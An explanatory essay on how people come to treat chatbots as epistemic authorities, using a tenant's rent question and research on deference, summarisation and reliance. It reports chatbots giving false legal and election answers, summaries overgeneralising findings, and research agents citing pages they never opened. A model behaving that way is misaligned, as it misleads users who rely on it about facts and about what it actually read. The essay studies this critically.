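# Informal epistemic authority and AI: how people come to take a machine's word and stop checking

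## What it means to take something on authority

A source has epistemic authority for a person when that person treats its word as settling a question because they think it is better placed to know. Doctors have this authority for their patients, and a dictionary has it for two people arguing over a spelling. The term comes from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people depend on one another for what they know. Since chatbots became common, philosophers and psychologists have asked whether people grant AI systems the same authority, although nobody appointed these systems as authorities and their makers warn that they make mistakes.

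Suppose a landlord writes to a tenant that her rent will go up by 12% next month. She doesn't know whether this is lawful, so she types the figures and the name of her city into a chatbot and asks. The chatbot replies in a few clear sentences that the increase is lawful because the landlord gave enough notice and no cap applies, and she pays it.

Many people are now in her position. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people, which the British law reform charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 respondents with a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help, information or advice.

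The reply the tenant got may well be correct, but someone who does not know the law cannot tell by reading it. In 2024, Rosalind Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC, got a reply from New York City's official chatbot that landlords faced no restrictions on residential rents. This was wrong, since New York has many rent-stabilised flats, as The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) pointed out. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the case is weak evidence of how often they go wrong today.

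### Testimony and dependence

The tenant learned something by testimony, which means she was told it rather than seeing it or working it out herself. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) retells an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. If a man takes a seashell out of his pocket, you believe he has one because you see it, but if he only mentions it, you believe him because he said so. Grice also noticed that a speaker who lays out a proof wants you to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not because you trust him. The chatbot's reply to the tenant took the form of an argument (enough notice, no cap, therefore lawful), but she still accepted the premises on the chatbot's word.

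Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburettor, that slums cause emotional disorders. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is short and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand.

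Hardwig argues that beliefs held on authority can be rational. Suppose A has good reasons to believe a proposition p and B has none. B's belief in p is still rational, Hardwig argues, if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are unusual because they are evidence that A has carried out the inquiry p requires, not evidence for p itself. The case for p gets no stronger when B learns about A. A chain of people who each rely on the next must therefore end with someone who has the evidence, or nobody has established p. On this account, B's belief can be rational even if B could not repeat A's inquiry, judge its quality or follow A's explanation of it.

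Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the analysis groups spent about 60 more on roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article.

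Hardwig concludes from this that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Someone who always did so would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. But he allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he says, she should suspend judgement if she can.

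In a footnote, Hardwig distinguishes merely believing that A has good reasons from having good reasons to believe that A does. A tenant who used the chatbot because it was already open in another tab merely believes that there are good reasons behind its answer. She would be better placed with a tool like the one in WUSF's *This AI chatbot helps renters know their rights* (2026), which a nonprofit law firm in Tampa launched in February 2026 and trained on material that its legal staff selected. If she knew who made the tool and chose its training material, she would have some evidence about the inquiry behind the answer.

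Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of this evidence a listener needs. John Locke thought that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. Reductionists, whose view is the closest to Locke's today, think a listener can gain knowledge from testimony only if they have grounds for trusting it that do not come from testimony. Thomas Reid, by contrast, held that people naturally tend to speak the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they are entitled to rely on both tendencies.

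Reid's argument depends on the speaker's truthfulness, so it may not apply to a chatbot. Testimony is usually defined as requiring a speaker who intends to communicate something, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI in social epistemology, observes that present systems probably lack such intentions. A chatbot's output may therefore be testimony only in a loose sense. Whatever the output is called, the tenant neither saw that the increase was lawful nor worked it out.

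### Jäger's definition

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) gives the definition that recent work on AI has adopted. A source is an epistemic authority for a person, in a given domain, at a given time and with respect to a given epistemic good, if and only if she correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help her reach her goals there, and the source has this ability because it is in a substantially better epistemic position than she is.

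Authority is limited to a domain. A plumber may treat a virologist as an authority on infections, while the virologist defers to the plumber on pipes. Chatbots blur this limit because people can ask about rent law, rashes and boilers in the same window, and nothing on the screen changes with the subject. Authority can also be lost over time. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. The loss is harder to notice when the legislature changes rent law and nobody updates a source that people rely on.

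The definition includes the good G because a person can know something without understanding it. The tenant can rely on a source that gives accurate verdicts if she wants only a correct yes or no, but she needs one that can explain if she wants to judge next year's increase herself. "Able and prepared to help" excludes a brilliant property lawyer who will not take her call or who explains the law in terms she cannot follow. "Substantially" excludes narrow leads, so someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

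The remaining phrase, "truly believes", requires both that S believe A is better placed and that this belief be true. Other accounts keep only one of these conditions. On what might be called the belief-only account, A is an authority for S if S thinks so. On the objectivist account, A is an authority for S if A is far better placed, whatever S thinks. The two accounts have different implications for the tenant's case.

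| Case | Belief-only | Objectivist | Jäger's combined account |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts a chatbot that is far more reliable than she is on rent law | Authority | Authority | Authority |
| She trusts a chatbot that is no more reliable than she is | Authority | No authority | No authority |
| She distrusts a chatbot that is far more reliable than she is | No authority | Authority | No authority |

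Jäger thinks the combined account is more appropriate. Its advantage is that racists and confused religious leaders do not become authorities merely because their followers look up to them. He concedes that it does not help with the practical problem that people often pick the wrong authorities. The belief-only sense is more useful for finding out whether an office has started to treat a chatbot as an authority, because an observer can study what the staff believe and do before anyone has settled how good the chatbot is.

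Whether a chatbot deserves to be treated as an authority is a separate question. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies Jäger's definition to AI and argues that some systems qualify. This raises the dispute over preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the vocabulary of authority altogether. It argues that calling authority misplaced presupposes that the system could deserve or fail to deserve trust, and that neither is possible for a language model. This is a serious objection to calling a chatbot an authority in Jäger's sense, but it doesn't apply to the belief-only sense, which requires nothing of the chatbot.

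The accounts also differ on whether authority passes from one person to the next. Suppose the tenant asks a neighbour who once worked for a letting agent, and the neighbour asks a chatbot without telling her. On the objectivist account, if the chatbot stands far above the neighbour and the neighbour stands far above the tenant, the chatbot is an authority for the tenant too. On the other two accounts it is not, even though she pays what its answer implied, because she does not know that anyone consulted a chatbot and so has no beliefs about it.

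Expertise, unlike authority, does not depend on who is asking. Jäger quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, for whom an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. A grandmother explaining how fish breathe may fall far short of that standard and still be an authority for her grandchild. Rieh (2010) points out in *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* that a person can be an expert without anyone realising it, whereas authority requires at least two parties. So a chatbot can become the tenant's authority without matching a housing lawyer, as long as it is much better informed than the tenant or, on the belief-only account, seems to be.

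### Authority that nobody conferred

Rieh, following the library scholar Patrick Wilson, distinguishes administrative authority, the power to command, from cognitive authority, influence over what other people think. A judge has both, because her ruling in a rent dispute binds the landlord and people also assume she knows the law. A leading scholar of housing law has only cognitive authority.

An appointment does not guarantee knowledge, but it gives outsiders some basis for judging who has it. In the certification process Sperber and colleagues describe, people who are already qualified assess the candidate, an institution publishes the result, and anyone who falsely claims the title faces sanctions. An outsider can find out who has passed even if the procedure is corrupt or the whole field is full of errors.

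Informal authority is epistemic authority that exists in practice without an office, credential or decision that grants it. The colleague whom everyone asks about spreadsheets has it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that a pocket calculator has it too, and that many people now treat generative AI the same way when they use it to compile material from the internet, summarise patient consultations and assess job applications. The paper ties legitimate authority to a sufficient understanding of what the technology does. Most people who use a calculator could say roughly what it does, but fewer could say what a chatbot does with a question about rent.

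A source gains this kind of authority when people stop looking further once they have its answer. If the tenant reads the chatbot's reply and then opens the city's housing page, the chatbot is one of her sources. If she pays after reading only the reply, the chatbot has probably become her authority on the matter, though she may have stopped for another reason, such as having no free evening before the rent was due. Trust is an attitude towards a source and reliance is acting on what it says, and either can occur without the other.

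Search engines were an earlier case. In 2010, Sperber and colleagues observed that people treated a high Google ranking as a sign of reliability, though they knew little or nothing about how Google produced it. Sperber and colleagues thought this reliance was tentative, because people went to the top pages first and then judged what they found there. A chatbot can return a single synthesis instead of a list of pages. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that judging who has authority can then pass from the user to the system.

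This kind of shift is easy to miss while it is happening. When a firm hires a lawyer, someone signs a contract and can later say when the firm began taking the lawyer's advice. Staff at a housing office can begin settling rent questions with a chatbot without any formal agreement, and a year later they may be unable to say when they started.

Providers also disclaim the role of authority. Kezia Hill, who oversees the training of the Tampa chatbot, told WUSF that users should not take its conversations as legal advice. She also said that attorneys had put in the information and verified it, and "now do with it what you will". Both statements are reasonable, but they leave the user with a verified answer that nobody vouches for in her case. Some of the philosophers Jäger discusses think ordinary telling works differently, because a speaker who tells you something implicitly adds "take my word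 for it" and so accepts the burden of justifying it if you ask. A disclaimer withdraws that offer, so a user who takes the chatbot's word anyway is relying on an authority that no one has formally claimed.

Each single act of reliance looks trivial. According to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice*, users commonly asked chatbots to explain legal jargon, draft complaints and check advice from lawyers. Nobody would call looking up jargon a transfer of authority, but checking a lawyer's advice is closer to one. Hardwig thought that a layperson who doubts one expert can generally do no better than turn to another, so a client who checks her lawyer's letter with a chatbot is using it as the second expert. That may be quite sensible, but it gives the chatbot far more authority than she might suggest by describing it as something she uses for emails.

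Users also can't count on noticing a chatbot's mistakes. When ten staff members of The Markup asked New York's chatbot whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers, it wrongly told all ten that they did not. A reporter had at one point received the correct answer. A landlord who asked only once would not have seen that the answer was wrong or that it varied, and the journalists found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information.

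### Vigilance, and asking how one knows

Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", the ordinary capacity to assess how reliable a speaker is and how plausible a claim is. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still pay some attention to where they are going, mostly without noticing that we do. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust.

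Some experiments had suggested instead that belief comes automatically and doubt has to be added afterwards. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues told participants that they would be learning words of Hopi, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted during the FALSE signal tended to remember the sentence as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to be on guard, because they could conclude nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, automatic acceptance disappeared. On this account, vigilance takes effort, and people keep it to a minimum when little seems to depend on the answer. If that is right, people are most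 likely to accept an answer unchecked when the question looks trivial. Sperber and colleagues say that several of their assumptions are speculative.

A listener can judge the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and means well, or the content, by noticing clashes with what she already believes. Someone who thought Gil was a doctor and then hears that he is 22 will see that she must give up one of the two beliefs, because medical training takes years. The tenant has hardly any beliefs about rent law for the reply to clash with, so she must rely almost entirely on her judgement of the source, and her usual methods for that may fail. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. Ross (2026), in *AI & tenancy advice*, written for a tenants' union in Australia,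 says that using a chatbot can feel like talking to a confident person, which people find trustworthy. It is much less clear what a chatbot's confidence is evidence of than a neighbour's, because a neighbour who is confidently wrong about the rent will face complaints from the people she misled.

An idea's popularity is a good reason to accept it only if the people who accept it came to it independently, and Sperber and colleagues think that people often overlook this when information spreads through a large population. Many reputations persist simply because everyone repeats them. A million other tenants using the same chatbot gives our tenant very little reason to trust it unless some of them have checked its answers.

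Most vigilance happens without attention, but anyone can also exercise it deliberately by asking "how do I know this?" Rieh poses a similar question for anyone under the influence of a cognitive authority: "What makes you think so?" The tenant could give several kinds of answer. She knows the date of the landlord's letter because she saw it. She knows that the increase is 12% because she calculated it from the old and new rents. She believes that no cap applies because of a source she can name, the chatbot, and she can ask in turn what its answer was based on. She may also feel sure of something, such as that a month's notice is always enough, with no idea where she picked it up.

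People commonly forget where they learned something, and this is often harmless, since hardly anyone remembers where they learned the capital of France. Forgetting does more damage when the source was a chatbot. Suppose a tenant asked one whether her rent increase was lawful, and some months later its answer feels like something she has always known. If she remembered the source, she could go back and ask which statute the answer rests on. But she remembers only that the increase was lawful, so she doesn't know where to start checking.

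## Listing what is handed over when a machine interprets

To decide whether a landlord may charge a rent increase, somebody has to interpret the law, which means selecting the relevant statutes, city rules and court decisions, weighing them, reconciling their conflicts and applying the result to the case. The tenant who paid after reading a chatbot's reply did almost none of this. She would have left some of it to other people even if she had used a library, so it helps to see who does each step.

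### Six steps to an answer

Interpretation starts with framing the question. "Is a 12% rent increase lawful?" contains several smaller questions, such as whether the landlord gave enough notice, whether a cap covers the building, and whether the lease allows an increase before it ends. The next steps are choosing sources, judging how far to trust each one, and reconciling them where they conflict. The last two are deciding how sure to be and then applying the general rule to this flat and this lease.

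| Step | Library | Page of search results | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The tenant, perhaps with a librarian's help | The tenant, when she picks her search terms | The tenant types a question, and the system settles what it amounts to |
| Choosing sources | Librarians stock the shelves, and she picks a handbook | The search engine finds and ranks pages, and she picks which to open | The system |
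| Judging them | The handbook's author, for the law behind it; the tenant, for the handbook | The tenant | The system |
| Reconciling conflicts | Mostly the handbook's author | The tenant | The system |
| Deciding how sure to be | The author's wording guides the tenant | The tenant | The system's wording, unless she discounts it |
| Applying the result | The tenant | The tenant | The system |

Suppose she searches the web and opens three pages. A landlords' association writes that her city has no cap. Someone in an old forum thread mentions a cap of 5%. According to the city's housing page, a cap exists but covers only buildings finished before a certain year. She has to notice that the thread is out of date and that the association has an interest, and then find out how old her building is. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* argues more generally that web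 search takes more time and effort than asking an AI system, but gives people occasions to compare sources and judge their quality. The tenant may well judge the sources badly, but because they disagree, she will almost certainly notice that she has to judge them.

The chatbot told her that no cap applies. In this version of the story, that is true only if her building is new enough. She never mentioned its age, so the system must have skipped the condition or treated it as met. Even if the answer is right, she cannot tell from the reply that it depended on the building's age. A synthesised answer can take over every step, not just the finding and ranking that a search engine does, and hide that there were any steps.

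A chatbot can ask how old the building is or state what it has assumed, and many link to their sources. But people often want the chatbot to apply the information to their situation for them. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers questions about the EU only from a database of articles its editors compiled, and links to them. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team reports that the approach works as long as the articles contain the answer, but that many users expected answers fitted to their own situation, which news articles can't supply. The editors had kept control of the sources, but these users wanted the chatbot to do the interpreting. The press release doesn't include a count of these users.

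### What a calculator takes over

Cognitive offloading means giving a tool a defined part of a task while keeping control of the reasoning. The tenant did this when she used a calculator to work out the size of the rent increase. If her old rent was 1,000 and the new one is 1,120, the calculator does the arithmetic, but she has to know to subtract the old rent from the new, divide the result by the old rent, and read the 0.12 on the display as 12%.

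*The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) divides such tasks into an input, a transformation and an output. Its example is splitting a restaurant bill. A calculator can add and divide, but it can't determine which numbers belong in the sum or why division is the right operation. It automates the transformation, while the person still frames the problem and interprets the result.

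In the 1970s, some teachers feared that children who relied on calculators would be unable to count if the batteries went dead. Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that using calculators and computers generally left mathematical learning unharmed or improved it modestly. Students who practised with calculators but took their tests without them gained little but did not get worse. The largest gains came where teachers had designed their lessons around the device. People who call language models "calculators for words" hope for the same outcome.

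Voinea and colleagues argue that the comparison fails because a language model can operate at all three stages. It can reframe the task, do the working and produce an output that already appears to contain its own interpretation and justification. Checking also takes more work. With a calculator, correct inputs give a correct result, so the user only needs to check what she typed. The tenant could phrase her question perfectly and still get a wrong answer, and she would have to do at least some of the interpreting herself to discover the error.

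Handing over interpretation is different because the user no longer decides exactly what she gives away. The tenant asked for a legal answer and, without deciding to, also handed over the judgement about which facts mattered. This can still fall well short of cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. She could have taken back one of the steps by asking what the chatbot's answer assumed about her building.

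### From looking things up to being told

Philosophers worried about search engines before they worried about chatbots. Michael Lynch argued in *The Internet of Us* (2016) that looking things up online can give people many facts but little understanding of why they are true or how they fit together. In a later book he turned to the rules of evidence people follow. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, quote his claim that an information culture is corrupt when the rules its participants profess are not the ones they more often use. A small example would be someone who says she always compares sources but believes whichever search result comes first.

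Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik think chatbots make this kind of corruption hard to detect. They describe a move from "distributed cognition", in which a person actively coordinates several sources of information, to "delegated cognition", in which an AI system does much of the cognitive work. Someone who googles a question has to formulate a query, move between sources, assess their credibility and piece together an understanding, whereas a chatbot gives them a finished answer, usually without the debates, methods and assumptions behind it.

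They add that this describes googling "in the good case scenario". A person who reads only one search result has delegated nearly as much as the tenant did, but to whoever wrote the page. Chatbot users can also still coordinate sources, for example by having the chatbot find five documents and then reading them. So the contrast is between coordinating sources, which a search engine makes easier, and delegating that work, which a chatbot makes easier.

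Lynch's worry about understanding would remain even if chatbots never made a mistake. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models reliably pass on information whose grounds other people established earlier, without having those grounds themselves. On this view, reliability is part of the problem, because people have less reason to understand something when they can count on getting the right answer. Hila's argument is philosophical, but experiments can test whether people do end up understanding less. They can also test the simpler question of whether the answers are faithful to their sources.

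### How conclusions grow in a summary

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had ten language models write 4,900 summaries of 200 journal abstracts and 100 full medical articles, then checked whether the summaries made broader claims than the originals. A summary could broaden a claim by dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients became one about patients in general. It could also change a finding from the past tense to the present or turn it into a recommendation.

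One of the originals reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a sweeping conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with *NEJM Journal Watch*'s expert-written digests of the same medical articles. The odds of a sweeping conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

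The measure was strict. It counted changing coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats to coffee "does not significantly increase" them as an overgeneralisation, though the change matters little to a reader. The study also measured only whether claims went further than the original, not whether they were true. The three Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so not every language model overgeneralised. A follow-up by Peters and colleagues, *Generics in science communication* (2026), raises the possibility that models overuse sweeping statements because they overrate the credibility of such statements.

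Developers have since replaced all ten models, so these percentages don't describe the models people use now, but the problem has lasted. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven newer systems on research questions that required combining many documents. They call a conclusion "smoothed" when some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

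To measure this, they extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent searched the documents the report cited for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially smoothed. For example, one report concluded that one way of building image generators looked more promising than its rival. A study it cited found that people preferred images made the first way, but a table in the same study showed the rival ahead on a standard test.

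The judge rated about a quarter of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 as materially smoothed, about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5, and between 85% and 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions by hand, one agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material smoothing, although the scores were rarely more than a point apart. The large gaps between systems are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

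Part of the cause was that the systems often had not opened the pages they cited, even though a list of citations looks like a list of things somebody has read. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Both worked mostly from what the search tool returned, which for Luna was short, truncated snippets. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two systems the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. This also suggests that the 2025 result, in which an accuracy prompt backfired, is no longer a safe guide to how models respond, although the wording of the instructions differed.

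Smoothing affects two of the tenant's six steps: reconciling conflicts and deciding how sure to be. Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems often dropped the conditions under which a result held. For example, "no cap applies to newer buildings" would become "no cap applies". Checking whether a cited page supports a claim might not reveal the omission, because a page on newer buildings would seem to support the broader claim.

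### Tests on the news

Most people never ask AI for a science summary, but many more ask about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 of the answers they collected in May and June 2025 and found at least one significant issue in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant.

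The assistants did best on plain facts. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Answering the last two questions requires a judgment about what counts as a trade war or a dictator. But the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a factual question, also had significant issues in 47% of answers, probably because the number kept changing. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

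The headline figure of 45% needs some care. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the answer was then marked by the broadcaster's own journalists, whose employer competes with these assistants for an audience. An answer with a bad link can also leave the reader with a true belief, so the 20% for accuracy is a better measure than the 45% of how often readers were misled. The assistants were also already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37% since its earlier round.

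These results describe free products from the middle of 2025, but they are still being cited. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU was calling for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, and cites the 45% figure in support. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, with similar results.

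Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the startup Forum AI ran a more recent test, putting election questions to eight chatbots. Nearly 40% of the answers contained at least one factual error, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which draws on a Japan Times story. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day itself as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. The real deadline was a week earlier, so a voter who relied on the answer could have missed it. Because the two tests used different questions and marking, they can't show whether chatbots got better or worse in between. But the newer models still got practical details wrong, and the tenant needed that kind of detail.

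### What people learn from a synthesis

An accurate answer might still teach less than a search. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Stadler and colleagues in which students researched a question with either ChatGPT or Google and then wrote a recommendation. The ChatGPT group reported less mental effort and made shallower arguments. In a much larger set of studies, with 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun found that people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, and that others were less likely to adopt their advice.

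Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), whose *Search or Chat?* summarises Melumad and Yun's work, expected the same result but did not find it. With colleagues, they asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against the proposal before and after their research. Search users added 2.58 new arguments on average and chatbot users 2.77. Reasoning scores were also nearly identical, at 2.85 out of 4 for search users and 2.82 for chatbot users. Chatbot users spent longer on the task, about eight minutes compared with five and a half.

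This is decent evidence that a chatbot does not ruin learning, but it doesn't overturn the larger study. The experiment was designed to detect a moderate effect and could have missed a small one. Most people already know some arguments about school uniforms and vegetarianism, so they had less to learn from either tool. Counting arguments also measures only the breadth of what someone has learned, since a person can list five arguments without seeing how they relate.

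Two other experiments suggest that this last difference matters. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), people who took their own notes during academic searches made more connections between concepts when they later wrote about the topic, while people whose searches were steered by an AI system covered more concepts. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who had learned with ChatGPT scored somewhat lower on a test than people who had used Google, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The ChatGPT group did significantly worse on a question that required them to apply what they had learned to a nutrition label, with 57% answering correctly. The two groups had not differed significantly on that question beforehand. A result on one question could be due to chance, but it fits with the idea that people get better at connecting and applying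 facts by doing it, as they do when they have to make sense of conflicting search results.

How people use the tool probably matters as much as which tool they use. Voinea and colleagues report that four meta-analyses from 2025 found moderate to large gains in achievement when students used language models. Most of the underlying studies lasted only weeks and had no follow-up, so they provide little evidence of what students retain. Students who question and revise the output seem to learn more than those who copy it.

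### People have always used digests

Hardly anyone reads the statutes. Tenants read leaflets and handbooks, doctors read summaries of clinical trials, and most people learn history from books by writers who visited the archives. The author of a tenants' handbook has already chosen, judged and reconciled the legal sources. If that is acceptable, it is not obvious why the same work becomes suspect when a machine does it.

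Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier findings that scientists and science reporters also frequently overgeneralise, and they note that experts wrote the human summaries in their comparison for other experts. University press offices, which have a reason to make findings sound exciting, might have done much worse. Singha Roy and colleagues scored only AI systems, so their study doesn't show how many smoothed conclusions a person would have produced from the same documents.

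A lay reader's own search is not a high standard either. As Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik point out, people searching online can pay too much attention to how professional a page looks. The tenant might have read the landlords' association's page, found it well designed and stopped. A chatbot that draws on the city's rules, the statute and a few court decisions could easily give a more accurate account of the law than she would have put together in an evening. The fair comparison is with what she would otherwise have done, and a good synthesis will often be more accurate than that.

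Still, a chatbot's reply differs from a handbook in two ways. Thousands of people read the same handbook, including lawyers who can spot a mistake and get it corrected in the next edition, while a chatbot writes a new digest for each person that usually nobody else reads. The handbook also leaves the reader to apply the rule to her own case. Its author doesn't know when her building went up, so he has to write that the cap covers buildings finished before a certain year, and she learns that the year matters. A chatbot could also tell her this in one sentence, such as "No cap applies if your building is newer than that, so check the date."

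## Testing whether people follow a machine that is wrong

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a tenant that no rent cap applies to her building, and she believes it. Her belief doesn't show whether she deferred to the chatbot, meaning that she adopted its answer because the chatbot gave it. She would believe the same thing if she had already known the rule or had looked up the age of her building. Deference can be detected only when the chatbot is wrong, because someone who defers will repeat the mistake, while someone who checks will often reach a different answer. Researchers who study deference therefore have to make the machine give wrong answers on purpose.

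Agreeing with a machine's wrong answer doesn't prove that a person deferred to it, because she may have believed that answer already. Researchers therefore usually ask for her answer twice, before and after she sees the machine's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them used this sequence. It lets researchers count how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

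About ten of the 22 studies used an older definition of over-reliance, which counts every case in which someone's final answer matches wrong advice. Under this definition, a person who makes a mistake, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and sticks to it counts as over-relying, even though the AI may not have influenced their answer.

### Weight of advice and discrimination

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

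weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the tenant guesses that the largest lawful increase is 4%, the chatbot tells her it is 12%, and she settles on 10%. She has moved 6 of the 8 points between her guess and the chatbot's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the chatbot, and 1 that she adopted its answer outright. The measure doesn't show whether she was right to move. With the same weight of 0.75, her error grows from 1 point to 5 if the real limit is 5%, but shrinks from 8 points to 2 if it is 12%.

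Many questions don't have numerical answers. For these, researchers count how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The gap between the two rates measures discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad.

A user who follows 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones has a gap of only 10 points, so she does nearly the same thing whether the advice is right or wrong. A user who follows 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gap of 40 points. She turns down a lot of good advice, but she is much better at spotting bad advice.

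Even so, whether the 70/30 user is right more often than the 90/80 user depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose every question has two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. The 70/30 user will be right 70% of the time however good the machine is, because she accepts 70% of its right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. If the machine is right with probability p, the 90/80 user is right with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p. That is 55% if the machine is right half the time and 86.5% if it is right 95% of the time. The two users do equally well when p is about 71%. Someone who followed every answer from the 95% machine would be right more often than either user, at 95%, despite having a gap of zero.

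Being able to tell good advice from bad therefore matters most when the machine is often wrong. A study that reports how often people followed bad advice should also report how often the advice was bad.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In the 1990s, the psychologists Mosier and Skitka wrote about automation bias, in which people either act on a wrong prompt from a machine or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

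Later experiments found people doing the opposite. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it afterwards, even when avoiding it was the worse choice. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's, which they called algorithm appreciation.

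Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys more recent experiments in economics and concludes that neither label describes people in general. They rely on AI in some settings and not in others, depending on what they know and what they stand to gain. Irlenbusch also notes that some people refuse an algorithm's advice on principle, so not every refusal is a miscalculation.

### Three experiments with a rigged chatbot

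The best-known test with a chatbot is by Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton School. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* adds a third system to the division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 3 is reasoning that takes place outside the brain, in an AI system. Shaw and Nave call it cognitive offloading when System 3 supports a person's own reasoning, and cognitive surrender when it replaces that reasoning. They expect surrender to be most likely when the AI answers fluently and confidently and the person is in a hurry or knows little about the subject.

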